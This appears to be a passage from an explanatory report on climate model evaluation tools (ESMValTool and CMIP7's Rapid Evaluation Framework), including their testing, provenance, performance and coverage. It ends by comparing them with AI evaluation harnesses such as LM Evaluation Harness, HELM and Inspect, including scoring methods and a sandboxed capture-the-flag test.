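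Gaps in the observations can also create a false error. For example, if three boxes of equal area have real temperatures of 25, 15 and −16 degrees, a perfect model averages 8 degrees. If the coldest box has no measurements, the observations average 20 degrees over the other two, and the model appears to be 12 degrees too cold. A recipe can prevent this with a masking step, in which ESMValCore removes a box from all datasets unless each has at least a user-set number of values there.

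The temperature recipe doesn't need this step because all four datasets cover the globe. ESMValCore averages the 360 monthly maps of each dataset into one and passes the four resulting maps to the script.

The developers chose the default order of steps to preserve as much information as possible, even where another order would be faster. Regridding comes before averaging over time or space. Because regridding first can weaken rainfall extremes, a scientist who studies them may have to change the order in the recipe. ESMValCore allows this, with some restrictions. For example, it can average across several models only after regridding has put their data on the same grid.

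### Why preparation is separate from analysis

In version 1, released in 2016, the diagnostic scripts did much of this preparation themselves. According to Righi and colleagues, this made the tool slow, duplicated code and left the documentation unclear. Scripts also handled the same operation differently. If two scripts regrid the same model's output in different ways, they can report different errors for that model, and a reader can't easily tell that the scripts caused the difference.

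For version 2, the developers moved the common steps into ESMValCore. They ran a typical recipe in both versions and got identical results, but the new version was about three times as fast. With many tasks running in parallel, it was about 33 times as fast as the old one.

The separation also divides the work by skill. Experienced programmers maintain the core package, where a mistake could affect every recipe. Scientists write most of the diagnostic scripts, in Python, R or NCL (an older language for weather and climate data). ESMValCore saves the prepared data to disk so that scripts in any of these languages can read it.

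The developers apply strict coding standards to the core package and looser ones to the scripts, because they fear that strict rules would discourage scientists from contributing. In the temperature example, the more strictly tested core package computes the averages, and a script does the subtraction and drawing.

### What the provenance record stores

ESMValTool attaches a provenance record to the plots and data files it produces. The record contains the metadata of the input files, the settings for the preparation steps and the script, and the software version numbers. It also lists the recipe's authors, the projects that funded them and the papers to cite. Tags for the subject and the type of statistic let a website sort thousands of plots. The record uses PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard that other programs can read.

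A reader who doubts a cold patch on one of the temperature maps can check the record for the input files, grid and version of ESMValCore used to make the map.

ESMValCore can log its own steps, but it cannot log which data a diagnostic script used for which plot unless the script reports this in a small file. The file, described on the *Diagnostic script interfaces* page of the ESMValTool documentation, is optional, but the provenance record is incomplete without it.

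Scripts have also recorded provenance incorrectly, and ESMValTool's *Changelog* lists several repairs. In version 2.7, for instance, the developers corrected misplaced records for diagnostics from the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report, and in version 2.10 they repaired the records of several NCL scripts.

### How contributions get in, and what happens before a release

Anyone can propose a new diagnostic, but it enters the package only after a technical review and a scientific review, which the project's site labels separately. Technical reviewers can use automatic checks on coding style and likely sources of error. These checks can find a badly written script, but only someone who knows the subject can judge whether a diagnostic's definition of the start of the monsoon, for example, makes sense.

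Of about 2,400 proposed changes, 129 have the label for technical approval and 101 have the label for scientific approval, according to ecosyste.ms. These counts are a poor measure of how many changes went in without review, because many proposals only edit the documentation or update installation files, and reviewers may not always add the label.

The ESMValTool team chooses tests according to the kind of code. According to *Reliable and reproducible Earth System Model data analysis with ESMValTool* (Predoi, Andela and Hassler, 2026), the team covers commonly used functions with unit tests, which check one function at a time, and integration tests, which check that the parts work together. For "one off" code, they rely on regression tests, which compare the latest output with earlier output. Before each release, they also run all the recipes from start to finish and use software to compare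 the figures.

Regression tests detect changes, so they miss errors that were there from the beginning. If a script has used the wrong years since it was added to the package, its output will still match the earlier output. The scientific review is the main chance to catch such a mistake.

A regression test also requires a recipe to give the same result each time it runs. One group of recipes did not do this until version 2.8, and the developers had to rewrite them.

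### Figures in the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report

ESMValTool's best-known results are in the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report, mainly in the chapter on human influence on the climate (Chapter 3 of the physical science volume). The tool's changelog lists code for nine figures in that chapter. Version 2.7 added the code for Figures 3.3, 3.4, 3.5, 3.13 and 3.15, and version 2.8 added the code for Figures 3.9, 3.19, 3.42 and 3.43.

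Some of these figures evaluate models. Figure 3.42 is a portrait diagram, and Figure 3.43 shows how well the models' maps correlate with observed ones. Other figures use the models to study the climate itself. Figure 3.9, for example, is about attribution, which means separating human from natural causes of change.

The IPCC's use of ESMValTool is a weaker endorsement than it may seem, because Veronika Eyring, the chapter's first author, helped design the tool. But the recipes are published, so people outside the IPCC can check how the figures were made.

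Version 2.10 added a recipe that reproduces Figure 9.3, from the chapter on the ocean. The graph shows the average sea surface temperature from 1850 to 2100, with one line for a low-emissions future and another for a high-emissions one. ESMValTool has to process hundreds of simulations to draw it, so the developers also used the recipe to test the software's speed.

### Speed and memory

Older versions of ESMValTool could run out of memory when a model had a very fine grid. *Advanced climate model evaluation with ESMValTool v2.11.0* (Schlund, Andela and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers reduced this problem with Dask, a Python library that splits large calculations into pieces.

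To find the highest temperature in a large file, Dask divides the data into chunks, finds the highest value in each chunk and then takes the highest of those. Several processors, even in different computers, can work on different chunks at the same time. The whole file never has to fit into memory at once.

Schlund and colleagues compared version 2.11 with version 2.8 on one or two nodes (individual computers) of Levante, a supercomputer at the German Climate Computing Centre. One test produced the ocean graph from the IPCC report. The other calculated the seasonal cycle of land temperature in three regions, using output from an atmospheric model with grid boxes about 0.14 degrees wide.

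| | Ocean graph, many models | Land temperature, one fine grid |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations | 238, from 33 models | 1 |
| Files | 3,708 | 11 |
| Input data | about 230 GB | 35 GB |
| Time with version 2.8, one node | about 3 h 27 min | about 40 min |
| Speed-up with 2.11, one node | 2.3 times | 23 times |
| Speed-up with 2.11, two nodes | 3.0 times | 44 times |

On one node, the new version takes about an hour and a half for the ocean graph and less than two minutes for the land temperatures. The gains differ so much because some work has to happen one step at a time. If a share *p* of the work can run in parallel on *n* processors, the greatest possible speed-up is

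$$s = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/n}$$

Under Amdahl's law, if 90 per cent of a program's work can run in parallel, ten processors make it about 5 times as fast, and no number of processors can make it more than 10 times as fast. For the ocean graph, ESMValTool still has to open thousands of files one at a time to read their labels and coordinates. Adding a second node therefore doubles the hardware in use but only cuts the time from about 90 minutes to 69.

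Users get most of these gains only if they set up the software correctly. Schlund and colleagues also timed five common preparation steps. With Dask's distributed scheduler, which assigns work to the processors, the steps ran between 1.7 and 50 times as fast as in version 2.8. With the simpler default scheduler, four of the five ran about as fast as in version 2.8.

The saving in memory may matter more to scientists without a supercomputer. The team repeated the land temperature test on a laptop with 16 GB of memory, keeping half of it free for the operating system. Version 2.8 failed because it could not load 35 GB of data into 8 GB of memory, while version 2.11 finished in less than half an hour. Schlund and colleagues point out that many researchers in the Global South have little access to large computers, although their countries are among those most affected by climate change.

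### Checking a simulation while it runs

A historical simulation can take a long time to run, and a set-up error may ruin it in the first few years. Version 2.12 has functions for finding such errors early. Lauer, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and benchmarking Earth system model simulations with ESMValTool v2.12.0*, explain how to compare a new or unfinished simulation with observations and the results of established models at the same time.

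The developers moved several metrics from individual diagnostic scripts into the core package, ESMValCore, including the bias, the root mean square error, the correlation and the earth mover's distance, which measures how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far, to match another. The temperature recipe could now leave the subtraction that gives the bias to ESMValCore. The same function can average an error over time to produce a map, or over the globe to produce a graph of how it changes from month to month.

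A recipe can also use an asterisk in place of a model's name to select every model that fits the rest of the line, so a single entry can request the first historical run of every CMIP6 model. ESMValTool downloads the files, calculates each model's error and shades the usual range on the plot. If the new simulation's error lies outside that range, the modeller should look into it.

An error inside the range may still be serious, because all the models may share it. Lauer and colleagues describe such errors as "acceptable for now", which suits a modeller who has to decide what to repair first. They use only one run per model, reasoning that models usually differ from one another far more than runs of the same model do. One run isn't enough for every test, though. CESM2's runs, for example, vary widely on PMP's measure of the Madden–Julian Oscillation.

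To demonstrate the functions, the team deliberately introduced an error into a simulation. They ran EMAC, a model of the atmosphere and its chemistry, with prescribed sea surface temperatures, and after five simulated years they replaced those temperatures with unrealistic averages. They acknowledge that the comparison with CMIP6 models was not entirely fair, since those models calculate their own sea temperatures. The test was also easy, because the team knew what was wrong and when it began. It is unclear how small an error a modeller would notice in practice. ICONEval, a framework that Lauer and others published in 2026, uses ESMValTool for similar checks during model development.

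### When a recipe fails

ESMValTool can only read data that follow the CMIP format or for which someone has written a fix. This is a particular problem for modellers who want to test a simulation before converting its output. The developers have added support for the raw output of selected models, but centres with other models have to convert their files or write the code themselves. For version 2, the developers adopted a new library with stricter checks. They had to write fixes for more datasets, and some observations that users had prepared for version 1 no longer loaded.

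A recipe can also stop working when nobody has changed it. ESMValTool relies on many other open-source libraries for arithmetic, tables and maps, and their developers release new versions on their own schedules. The changelog lists many repairs made necessary by these releases. For example, a stratosphere diagnostic used a feature that did not work with version 3.7.1 of the plotting library matplotlib, and version 2 of the table library pandas required changes to other diagnostics.

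These faults usually stop the program, so the user knows something is wrong. A fault that changes the numbers without stopping it is more dangerous. In version 2.9, the developers blocked one release of numpy, the library that handles most of the arithmetic, because of what they called a "severe masking bug". Masks determine which boxes count towards an average, so a fault in them could produce a believable but wrong map.

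The developers test recipes before a release and publish a list of those that fail. They also supply a file with the exact version of every library, so users can install a combination known to work. Neither measure prevents new failures. In October 2026, the team behind climate-ref, the software that runs the REF, had to require a newer version of the map-drawing library cartopy for ESMValTool because a diagnostic on the causes of fire was failing while drawing maps.

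## How new simulations are tested as they are published

Hassler and colleagues blame the failure of automatic testing in CMIP6 on files that did not follow the agreed format, not on the technology. If a file uses the name `precip` for rainfall instead of the prescribed `pr`, for example, a program that searches for `pr` will not find the data.

The packages were probably part of the problem too. Hoffman and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Hassler's, write that evaluation tools had no common standard, so just running one could take a lot of work. For CMIP7, the same community tightened the rules for files and built the Rapid Evaluation Framework (REF) to run the packages together.

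The REF grew out of CMIP's Model Benchmarking Task Team, for which CMIP's governing panel called for members in November 2022. The team at first only reviewed existing methods and software, but then saw a chance to make evaluation part of publishing a simulation. The panel approved the REF's design in July 2024, and programming started that October. By March 2025, a prototype could run a few diagnostics on a sample of CMIP6 output, and a beta version followed on 27 May. The first full version came out on 7 October 2025 with results for CMIP6 models, as CMIP's *Launch of the Rapid Evaluation Framework!* (2025) announced. The version for CMIP7 came out at a workshop in Kyoto on 9 March 2026, before the archive had opened for CMIP7 output.

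### From a published file to a result

Hoffman and colleagues compare the REF to continuous integration, a practice in which tests run automatically whenever someone changes the code. In the REF, a newly published simulation starts the tests. The process then follows four steps, which the developers call ingestion, solve, execute and visualise.

During ingestion, the REF finds new simulations through the archive's stream of announcements or by checking for new files at regular intervals. It reads each file's metadata, such as the model, experiment and variable, and stores this in a database with the file's location. The REF also registers reference datasets in the database, and it uses only data registered there.

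Each diagnostic specifies the data it requires, according to climate-ref's documentation. A photosynthesis diagnostic, for example, might require simulated photosynthesis from a historical run and an estimate based on observations. In the solve step, a program called the solver compares these requirements with the database and lists the calculations that the available data allow.

In the execute step, the REF places these calculations in a queue, and separate programs called workers take them from it. Each package has its own workers, so operators can give a slow package more computing power without changing the others. The workers can read the archive's files but not change them.

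In the last step, the REF publishes the metrics and figures on a public dashboard. Other programs can request the same results through an API. Visitors can see which datasets went into a result and download the figures and the log of the calculation.

For photosynthesis, the dashboard plots each model's seasonal cycle next to the observed one. Hoffman and colleagues illustrate this with two arbitrarily chosen CMIP6 models. In CanESM5-1, global photosynthesis peaks too high and too late in the year. ACCESS-ESM1-5 gets the global timing about right, but its seasonal swing is too weak. In the tropics, the same model simulates too much photosynthesis and its timing is worse, which the global curve doesn't show.

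### When a centre publishes a second run

The solver runs repeatedly as data arrive. Redoing every calculation each time would waste a great deal of computing time, so the REF stores a hash of the datasets behind each calculation. A hash is a short code computed from a larger body of data. It is always the same for identical data and almost certainly different if the data change.

The REF also groups calculations. For example, if a diagnostic handles each model and experiment separately, all its calculations for the historical simulation of ACCESS-ESM1-5 belong to one group. According to climate-ref, each group has a "dirty" flag that, when set, means the group still has to run.

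Suppose a centre publishes one historical run of an invented model, Alpha-1. The solver creates the groups that the run makes possible and marks them dirty. The workers do the calculations, and the REF clears the dirty flags. The next time the solver runs, it finds the same hashes and no dirty flags, so it schedules no new calculations.

A month later, the centre publishes a second historical run of Alpha-1. What happens next depends on how each diagnostic groups its data:

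| Data in one group | Effect of the second run | What the REF calculates |
|---|---|---|
| One run of one model | Creates a new group and leaves the old one alone | The second run only |
| All historical runs of one model | Changes the hash of Alpha-1's group | Both runs of Alpha-1 |
| All historical runs of all models | Changes the hash of the shared group | All the models together |

The last row means that a centre's results can be recalculated when another centre publishes something. climate-ref's *Using pre-computed results* shows a diagnostic that groups data by experiment alone. The diagnostic examines the climate at set levels of global warming, such as 1.5 or 2 degrees, and keeps CMIP6 and CMIP7 models in separate groups.

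The REF handles replacement files the same way. If the Alpha-1 centre finds a mistake in its first run and publishes a corrected version, the hash changes and the REF calculates the result again. Updating a reference dataset changes the hash of every calculation that uses it, so the REF can test old simulations against new observations without anyone listing which simulations to retest.

Correcting a diagnostic's code doesn't change the hash, because the data are the same, but the people who run the REF can mark the affected groups as dirty by hand. If a calculation fails because the computer ran out of memory or disk space, the REF retries it automatically. If it fails because of a bug in the diagnostic, climate-ref clears the flag and doesn't retry until an operator intervenes or new data arrive, since the same bug would make it fail again.

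Failures are common enough to appear in the documentation's sample output, where 12 of 19 calculations for the global warming diagnostic had succeeded. The 19 calculations belong to only four groups, and three of them had at least one success, so this doesn't mean seven results are missing.

For some diagnostics, the dashboard plots each run as a separate point, so visitors can see the spread. The REF does not yet give a range showing how much its estimates of model performance could vary by chance. Hoffman and colleagues call adding one a priority for later versions.

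### How the packages return results in one form

Several groups of scientists wrote the packages in the REF over many years, for different purposes. ILAMB produces linked web pages for people to browse. ESMValTool produces plots and data files with provenance records. PMP offers a database of statistics. (CMIP often counts three packages instead of four, because ILAMB and its ocean counterpart IOMB share most of their code.)

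The REF joins them through Coordinated Model Evaluation Capabilities (CMEC), a project that sets light standards for how evaluation packages run and what their output looks like. Once a package finishes a calculation, the REF copies the numbers and figures from the CMEC output into its database. A simplified entry might have bias as the metric, photosynthesis as the variable, Alpha-1 as the model, the tropics as the region and 0.4 as the value. An entry from another package would have the same kinds of label, so the dashboard can read both in the same way.

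Each package already had users outside the REF, so the developers made it a rule to change the packages as little as possible. They spent a lot of time finding out what the packages had in common and often built several prototypes before one worked. They also tried to limit how much of the REF a scientist has to understand to add a diagnostic.

Results in the right form can still be wrong. The climate-ref changelog for version 0.20.2, dated 27 October 2026, describes a fault in a diagnostic of regional climate trends. When an output file contained both the model's trends and those of the reference dataset, the REF could report the reference trends as the model's. A reader might then have concluded that the model was excellent. The fault would not have stopped the program, because the numbers were plausible and in the expected place.

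Nor does the common form make an ILAMB score comparable with a PMP error, although both are in the same database.

The REF uses only one package to calculate each diagnostic. Sometimes two packages measured the same thing by different methods, as with the spurious second band of tropical rain, and the developers chose the one that needed less computing and fewer variables. This is a sensible way to save resources, and it gives readers one figure instead of two that disagree. But because the REF never checks one package against another, readers can't see how much a result depends on the method.

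### What the first version covers

The first version uses only monthly averages. The task team selected its diagnostics after consulting the community. They cover five areas, which CMIP calls realms: the atmosphere, the ocean and sea ice, land and land ice, the Earth system as a whole, and impacts and adaptation. The plan was for five or six diagnostics in each realm. Together the diagnostics need 80 variables, which the task team added to the official list of output that CMIP7 asks centres to provide.

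One diagnostic measures how much sea ice disappears for each degree of global warming. If the Arctic lost 2 million square kilometres of September ice while the world warmed by 0.8 degrees, the loss would be 2.5 million square kilometres per degree. A model that lost the same area but warmed by 1.2 degrees would lose only about 1.7 million per degree. Comparing ice area alone would not reveal that the model reached the right loss by warming too much. The actual diagnostic fits a line through all the years instead of comparing two dates. Hoffman and colleagues report that CMIP models have consistently lost too little Arctic ice per degree, and that very few get both the ice loss and the warming right.

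Another diagnostic tests the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north near the surface and returns cold water south at depth. The REF calculates the strength of this flow at 26.5 degrees north, where an array of instruments has measured it. The reference record runs from April 2005 to February 2023, and CMIP7's historical simulation ends in 2021, so they overlap for less than 17 years, a little over half the usual thirty-year period.

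The REF also calculates some quantities that have no observations to compare them with, such as equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming after carbon dioxide doubles.

Because the data are monthly averages, the first version can't test how well a model simulates individual storms, short heatwaves or daily downpours, so it omits PMP's tests of extreme daily rainfall and of the Madden–Julian Oscillation. Hoffman and colleagues describe daily and shorter data as a significant next step, since short events such as storms cause much of the damage that planners worry about. The developers also dropped three diagnostics from the original list because none of the packages had code for them: the heat stored in the ocean, large waves in the atmospheric circulation, and the spread between runs of the same model.

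Two ESGF nodes, the Centre for Environmental Data Analysis in Britain and Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, publish the reference datasets for the REF. The datasets must have an open licence, unless the provider gives special permission, and should extend at least to the end of 2016, though some don't yet. ESA Climate Office's *New tool accelerates climate model assessment* lists four datasets supported by the European Space Agency that are already in use, on Arctic sea ice, Antarctic sea ice, snow cover and ozone. Others, including records of sea surface temperature and clouds, are in preparation.

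Most of the diagnostics currently compare a model with a single best estimate from observations and ignore the uncertainty in that estimate. Data providers often don't supply enough information about the uncertainty, and when they do, the people who write diagnostics may not know how to apply it. The REF's developers have written rules for including this information in the data files, and plan to use several reference datasets for the same variable.

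### Why the REF does not test every submitted model

The public dashboard deliberately omits some models whose output centres have submitted. The CMIP Panel agreed that the REF would not evaluate output that breaks the rules for metadata and naming. If the REF can't process a simulation, its operators flag it or leave it off the dashboard.

The archive checks each file before it is published. CMIP (2026) told modelling centres that their files must pass the most serious tests in a checking program, and that the archive may remove data that don't comply. Centres also have to register their model and its grids, and other scientists review each registration.

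A file can pass all this and still be unsuitable for the REF, because some of the REF's checks are stricter than the archive's. The packages also have their own requirements, and the REF is fully functional only for output that meets all of them, according to CMIP's *Climate – Rapid Evaluation Framework CMIP7 Quality Checklist* (2026). If a centre has published only some of the 80 variables, the solver schedules the diagnostics for which it has data, and the model is missing from the others.

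Although ESMValCore has fixes for known faults, the REF's developers leave it to the centres to format their output correctly. This makes automatic testing practical and gives the people who know the model best a reason to correct the files. But it also affects which models appear on the dashboard, because a small centre may have a good model but too few staff to format its output.

If the dashboard omits an untested simulation, readers may take the spread of results it shows for the spread of all CMIP7 models. Listing the simulation as untested is much better, because readers then know that something is missing. Centres can also run the REF themselves before they publish, to find and correct problems that would leave a simulation untested.

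### CMIP7 results by late 2026

The REF launched in Kyoto about twelve weeks before centres could publish CMIP7 data, so at first it had no new simulations to test. CMIP planned to open the archive for the data on 11 May 2026, then moved the date to 1 June, and on 4 June told centres that they could publish. Automatic testing removes the delay between publication and evaluation, but evaluation still has to wait until centres publish.

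Some centres may also have had to repeat work. In February 2026, CMIP warned centres of an error in the ozone data it supplies as an input to historical simulations. The corrected data contain about 10 per cent more ozone. CMIP asked centres that use these data to rerun the affected simulations if they could, and offered guidance to those that couldn't. The first CMIP7 historical simulations may therefore not all use the same ozone data, and a difference between two models on the dashboard could come partly from their inputs.

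CMIP's page on the REF gives no count of the CMIP7 models on the dashboard. On 23 September 2026, it still described CMIP7 output as arriving "in due course". By mid-November, some data had reached the archive or were on the way. EERIE's *All things CMIP7* (2026), from a European project on fine-scale ocean modelling, describes a 16 November seminar on results from data "submitted to the CMIP7 ESGF portal (or on the way)", including data from a Met Office model.

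CMIP says that nobody should use the REF to draw conclusions about CMIP7 as a whole until at least three centres have published and at least three models are available. Above that minimum, the dashboard is to show a warning that the results are preliminary until both numbers exceed 20. This is a useful precaution because the first models may not be typical of the rest. Counting centres as well as models also guards against misreading the model count, since one centre can publish several closely related models.

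There is little independent evidence of how well the REF serves its users. About 107 people registered for a demonstration and feedback sessions in 2025, and their comments helped the developers improve the tutorial and fix problems on large computers. CMIP's *Scientists launch open-access framework to rapidly evaluate next-generation climate models* (2026) quotes six scientists who praise the system. One, Jared Lewis, says such results would have saved him months over his career. But Lewis managed the team that built the REF, and the other five belong to the task team or the CMIP Panel. They know the problem well, but their praise doesn't show whether an outside researcher can find and understand a result.

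The next IPCC report will be a better test, because its authors are among the main intended users. Carbon Brief's *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science* reported that CMIP recommended publishing the data more widely by the end of 2026 so that these authors could assess it, although countries had not yet agreed when the reports would come out. CLIVAR, a research programme on the ocean and climate, gives the deadline for papers as 15 March 2027, just over nine months after the archive opened. It has scheduled a three-day workshop in January 2027 to compare CMIP7 models with observed trends, using whichever simulations are available by then.

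## How AI evaluation harnesses work, and how they differ from the climate packages

The REF cannot test a climate model until the centre that runs the model has published a simulation. AI developers have no comparable archive of their models' answers, so an evaluation harness has to send questions to the model and collect the responses itself before scoring them.

Most harnesses test language models. These models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, a language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. It writes by choosing one token, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation.

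The LM Evaluation Harness, from the research group EleutherAI, includes more than 60 benchmarks with hundreds of subtasks. As Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues explain in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), its developers let users choose which benchmarks to run but recommend settings for each one. The harness resembles ESMValTool in this respect.

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is closer to the REF. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) built it to run the same tests on many models under the same conditions. Before that, developers had tested some prominent models on entirely different tasks. HELM began with 16 core scenarios and measured accuracy alongside six other qualities, including fairness, toxicity and efficiency. According to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*, a page from outside Stanford, CRFM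 stopped adding features and evaluations to HELM on 1 June 2026, and volunteers now maintain the code.

The third harness, *Inspect*, can also test models that carry out tasks on a computer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, develops it with Meridian Labs. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, has more than 200 ready-made tests.

### From a task file to a prompt

Suppose a quiz about deserts includes the question "Does it rain in the Atacama Desert?" The possible answers are "no" and "rarely", and the second is correct. To run the quiz in EleutherAI's harness, a user writes a task file, which could look like this:

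```yaml
task: desert_quiz
dataset_path: example/desert_quiz
test_split: test
fewshot_split: train
num_fewshot: 2
output_type: multiple_choice
doc_to_text: "Question: {{question}}\nAnswer:"
doc_to_choice: "{{choices}}"
doc_to_target: answer
metadata:
  version: 1.0
```

The `doc_to_text` line is the prompt template. For each question in the dataset, the harness replaces `{{question}}` with that question's text. `doc_to_choice` supplies the possible answers, and `doc_to_target` gives the position of the correct one. Positions start from zero, so the dataset lists the answer to the Atacama question, the second choice, as 1.

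The setting `num_fewshot: 2` puts two solved questions before the real one to show the model what form its answer should take. The harness normally picks these examples at random from another part of the dataset. Users can also use the first examples in the file or write their own.

A space at the end of a prompt template can affect a model's score. The LM Evaluation Harness guide *Your First Task* warns users not to end the template with a space, because the harness adds one before the answer. Models usually treat a word and the space before it as a single token. If the space were already in the prompt, the harness would have to score an answer such as "rarely" without it, which may be a different token that was uncommon in that position in the model's training data.

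A task file does much the same job as an ESMValTool recipe. A user can reword the prompt by changing one line and run the test again, and the version number at the end helps others tell which wording produced a result. Users can also switch to a standard layout from the command line. For example, `desert_quiz@mcqa` would show the model the possible answers with letters beside them.

In HELM, by contrast, a scenario supplies the questions, an adapter sets how the model generates its answers, and one or more metrics score them. A "run spec" combines the three, according to Stanford CRFM's *Code Structure*. To start a test, the user names the run spec and the model in a short line such as `med_qa:model=openai/gpt2`, an example from Stanford CRFM's *Run Entries*.

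### Scoring by probability

With the desert quiz set up as above, the model doesn't write anything. The harness places each possible answer after the prompt and reads the probability that the model gives to every token in it. It then adds the logarithms of those probabilities:

$$\log P(a \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(a_i \mid x, a_1, \ldots, a_{i-1})$$

Here *x* is the prompt and *a* is an answer of *m* tokens. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. The results are negative, and the closer one is to zero, the more probable the answer. Suppose the model gives these values:

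| | "no" | "rarely" |
|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | −2.0 | −3.0 |
| Length in characters | 2 | 6 |
| Log-probability per character | −1.0 | −0.5 |

The harness picks "no" if it compares total log-probabilities, because "no" has a probability of about 0.14 and "rarely" has about 0.05. It picks "rarely" if it compares log-probabilities per character. For multiple-choice tests, the harness reports both results, as `acc` and `acc_norm`. The same model probabilities therefore count as a right answer to this question under one metric and a wrong answer under the other.

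EleutherAI's *Multiple Choice Normalization* explains that each extra token usually lowers an answer's total log-probability, so the total tends to favour short answers. Dividing by length corrects for this but can overcorrect. After "hippopot", for example, the remaining letters are nearly certain, so they lengthen the answer but barely lower its total.

Length can be measured in several ways. GPT-3's developers mostly divided an answer's log-probability by its number of tokens, but models split words into tokens differently. If one model treats "rarely" as a single token, its value per token is −3.0, and "no" scores higher at −2.0. If another model splits "rarely" into three tokens, its value is −1.0, and it scores higher than "no". Two models could therefore give every answer the same total probability and still get different scores, so EleutherAI's harness leaves this metric out.

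The documentation is less consistent about the alternative, `acc_norm`. EleutherAI's post and Biderman and colleagues describe it as dividing by the number of bytes, the units in which computers store text. The current code, in LM Evaluation Harness' *Metrics*, divides by the number of characters and has a separate metric for bytes. The two counts are the same for plain English, but an accented letter usually takes two bytes, so the choice could matter where only some of the answers contain accents.

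Another method compares the probability of an answer after the question with its probability without the question. A common word such as "no" is fairly likely in any context, so the method gives it less credit. GPT-3's developers used this method on only three benchmarks. EleutherAI notes that the only reason they gave for choosing those three was that it improved the results.

Choosing among these rules is a matter of judgment, like choosing how to turn a rainfall error into a score. No rule is correct in the way a unit conversion is. In an AI evaluation, though, the choice can cause a right answer to be marked wrong.

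Unlike the root mean square error, accuracy also doesn't measure how wrong an answer was. The harness offers a closer equivalent, the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones. In the example, the harness rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1, which gives 0.73 for "no" and 0.27 for "rarely". The correct values are 0 and 1, so the Brier score is 0.73² + 0.73², or about 1.07. A model that gave each answer a probability of 0.5 would score 0.5, and a perfect one would score 0.

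### Scoring what the model writes

Most people use language models by reading what they write, and many tests now score that written text. If asked whether it rains in the Atacama, a model might write, "It does, but hardly ever." A program that looks for the word "rarely" would mark this answer wrong, even though a person would mark it correct.

Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem. A model can word the same answer in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing are the language models under test. Testers can limit the possible answers, as multiple choice does, have a model grade the responses, or pay people to grade them.

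When the answer is a number, a harness can often extract it from a model's output with a search pattern. In EleutherAI's harness, this step is called a filter. One example in LM Evaluation Harness' *Filters* searches for "The answer is" followed by a number. If a model outputs "so she has 18 apples left", the filter finds no match, and the model loses the mark even if 18 is correct. The score therefore partly measures whether the model followed the expected format.

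A harness can apply several filters to the same responses. In the guide's example for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model generates 64 solutions to each problem. The harness then scores the first solution, the most common answer among the first eight, and the most common answer among all 64. If the first solution is wrong but five of the first eight reach the correct answer, the model fails the problem by the first method and passes it by the second.

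Inspect can use a model to grade answers that no pattern can match. For example, it can prompt a model to judge whether 2x+3 and 3+2x are equivalent. By default, the model under test grades its own answers. Users can choose a different grader, and probably should, because a model that misunderstands a question may make the same mistake when it grades the answer. Graders also make errors of their own, whichever model is used.

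The harness then combines the marks into one number, which depends on how they are weighted, as it does for maps. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, has 57 subjects with different numbers of questions. On a smaller test with two subjects, a model that answers 90 of 100 law questions and 450 of 900 history questions correctly gets 54 per cent of all the questions right, but its average over the two subjects is 70 per cent. MMLU's official script averages over questions. According to Biderman and colleagues, averaging over subjects instead changes MMLU results by several percentage points, and reports often don't state which method was used.

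EleutherAI's harness also gives a standard error, an estimate of how much the score might change with a different sample of similar questions. HumanEval, a programming test, has only 164 problems. If a model solves half of them, its score has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so a lead of 2 points over another model could easily be due to the choice of problems. The standard error doesn't measure how much the score would change if the same model answered the same questions again. To measure that, testers have to repeat the test, much as climate modellers repeat a simulation.

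### When the test is a task, not a question

Testing whether a model can break into a computer, for example, takes more than a prompt and an answer key. Inspect's documentation includes such a test, in which the model has to find a "flag", a short piece of secret text on a Linux machine. The test uses five components.

The *dataset* contains the instructions for each challenge, the files to place on the machine and the correct flag. The *solver* controls how the model works on the challenge. For a simple quiz, it may only send the question and collect the reply. For these challenges, it runs a loop in which the model chooses an action, sees the result and continues until it submits an answer.

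The *tools* let the model act. A language model only produces text, so it can't open a file by itself. It writes a request to run a command, and Inspect runs the command and returns the output to the model as text. In this test, the model can use the Linux command line and Python.

The *sandbox* is an isolated environment where those commands run. Without one, a model trying to break into a computer during a test would run its commands on the tester's own machine. The UK AI Security Institute found existing sandboxes too limited for many of its tests. Some, for example, could run Python code safely but gave the model no access to files or the internet. So the Institute built and released its own sandbox plugins for Inspect.

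The *scorer* checks whether the submitted answer contains the flag. This is the easiest part to automate because the flag is either there or not.

A test of this kind needs all five, whereas a quiz can run without tools or a sandbox. Changing almost any of the five can change the score. The example allows three attempts per challenge and at most 30 messages. If a model has a 40 per cent chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in three is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 per cent. Inspect also limits tool output to 16 kilobytes by default, so if a model prints a long file, the line with the flag may be cut off.

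Users can replace the solver with a commercial coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex CLI. The result then depends on both the model and the agent, so the same model may do better or worse with another agent.

### How the parts compare

Despite the different subjects, most parts of a harness have a counterpart in the climate packages:

| Purpose | Climate package | AI harness |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the test | Recipe | Task file |
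| Provide the standard | Reference dataset | Answer key or grading instructions |
| Prepare the output | Regridding, masks, corrections to files | Filters that extract the answer |
| Calculate the result | Diagnostic script and metrics | Scorer and metrics |
| Record how it came about | Provenance record | Log |

An answer key is simpler than a reference dataset because chance variations in the weather don't affect it. It may contain mistakes, but people can correct them, whereas they can't go back and collect missing weather observations, such as rainfall in 1950 at a place that had no gauge.

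ESMValTool's provenance record can identify the input files because they are in an archive where anyone can find them, whereas the log of an AI test may hold the only copy of the model's answers. Inspect therefore saves the details of every question by default and has a viewer for going through a test step by step. EleutherAI's harness saves the answers if the user asks for them. According to Stanford CRFM's documentation, HELM records the settings and statistics of each run in a set of files.

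A reader with such a log can see whether a model failed because its answer was wrong or because the filter missed a correct answer. A provenance record doesn't show this, but climate scientists need it less because simulated temperatures are already numbers.

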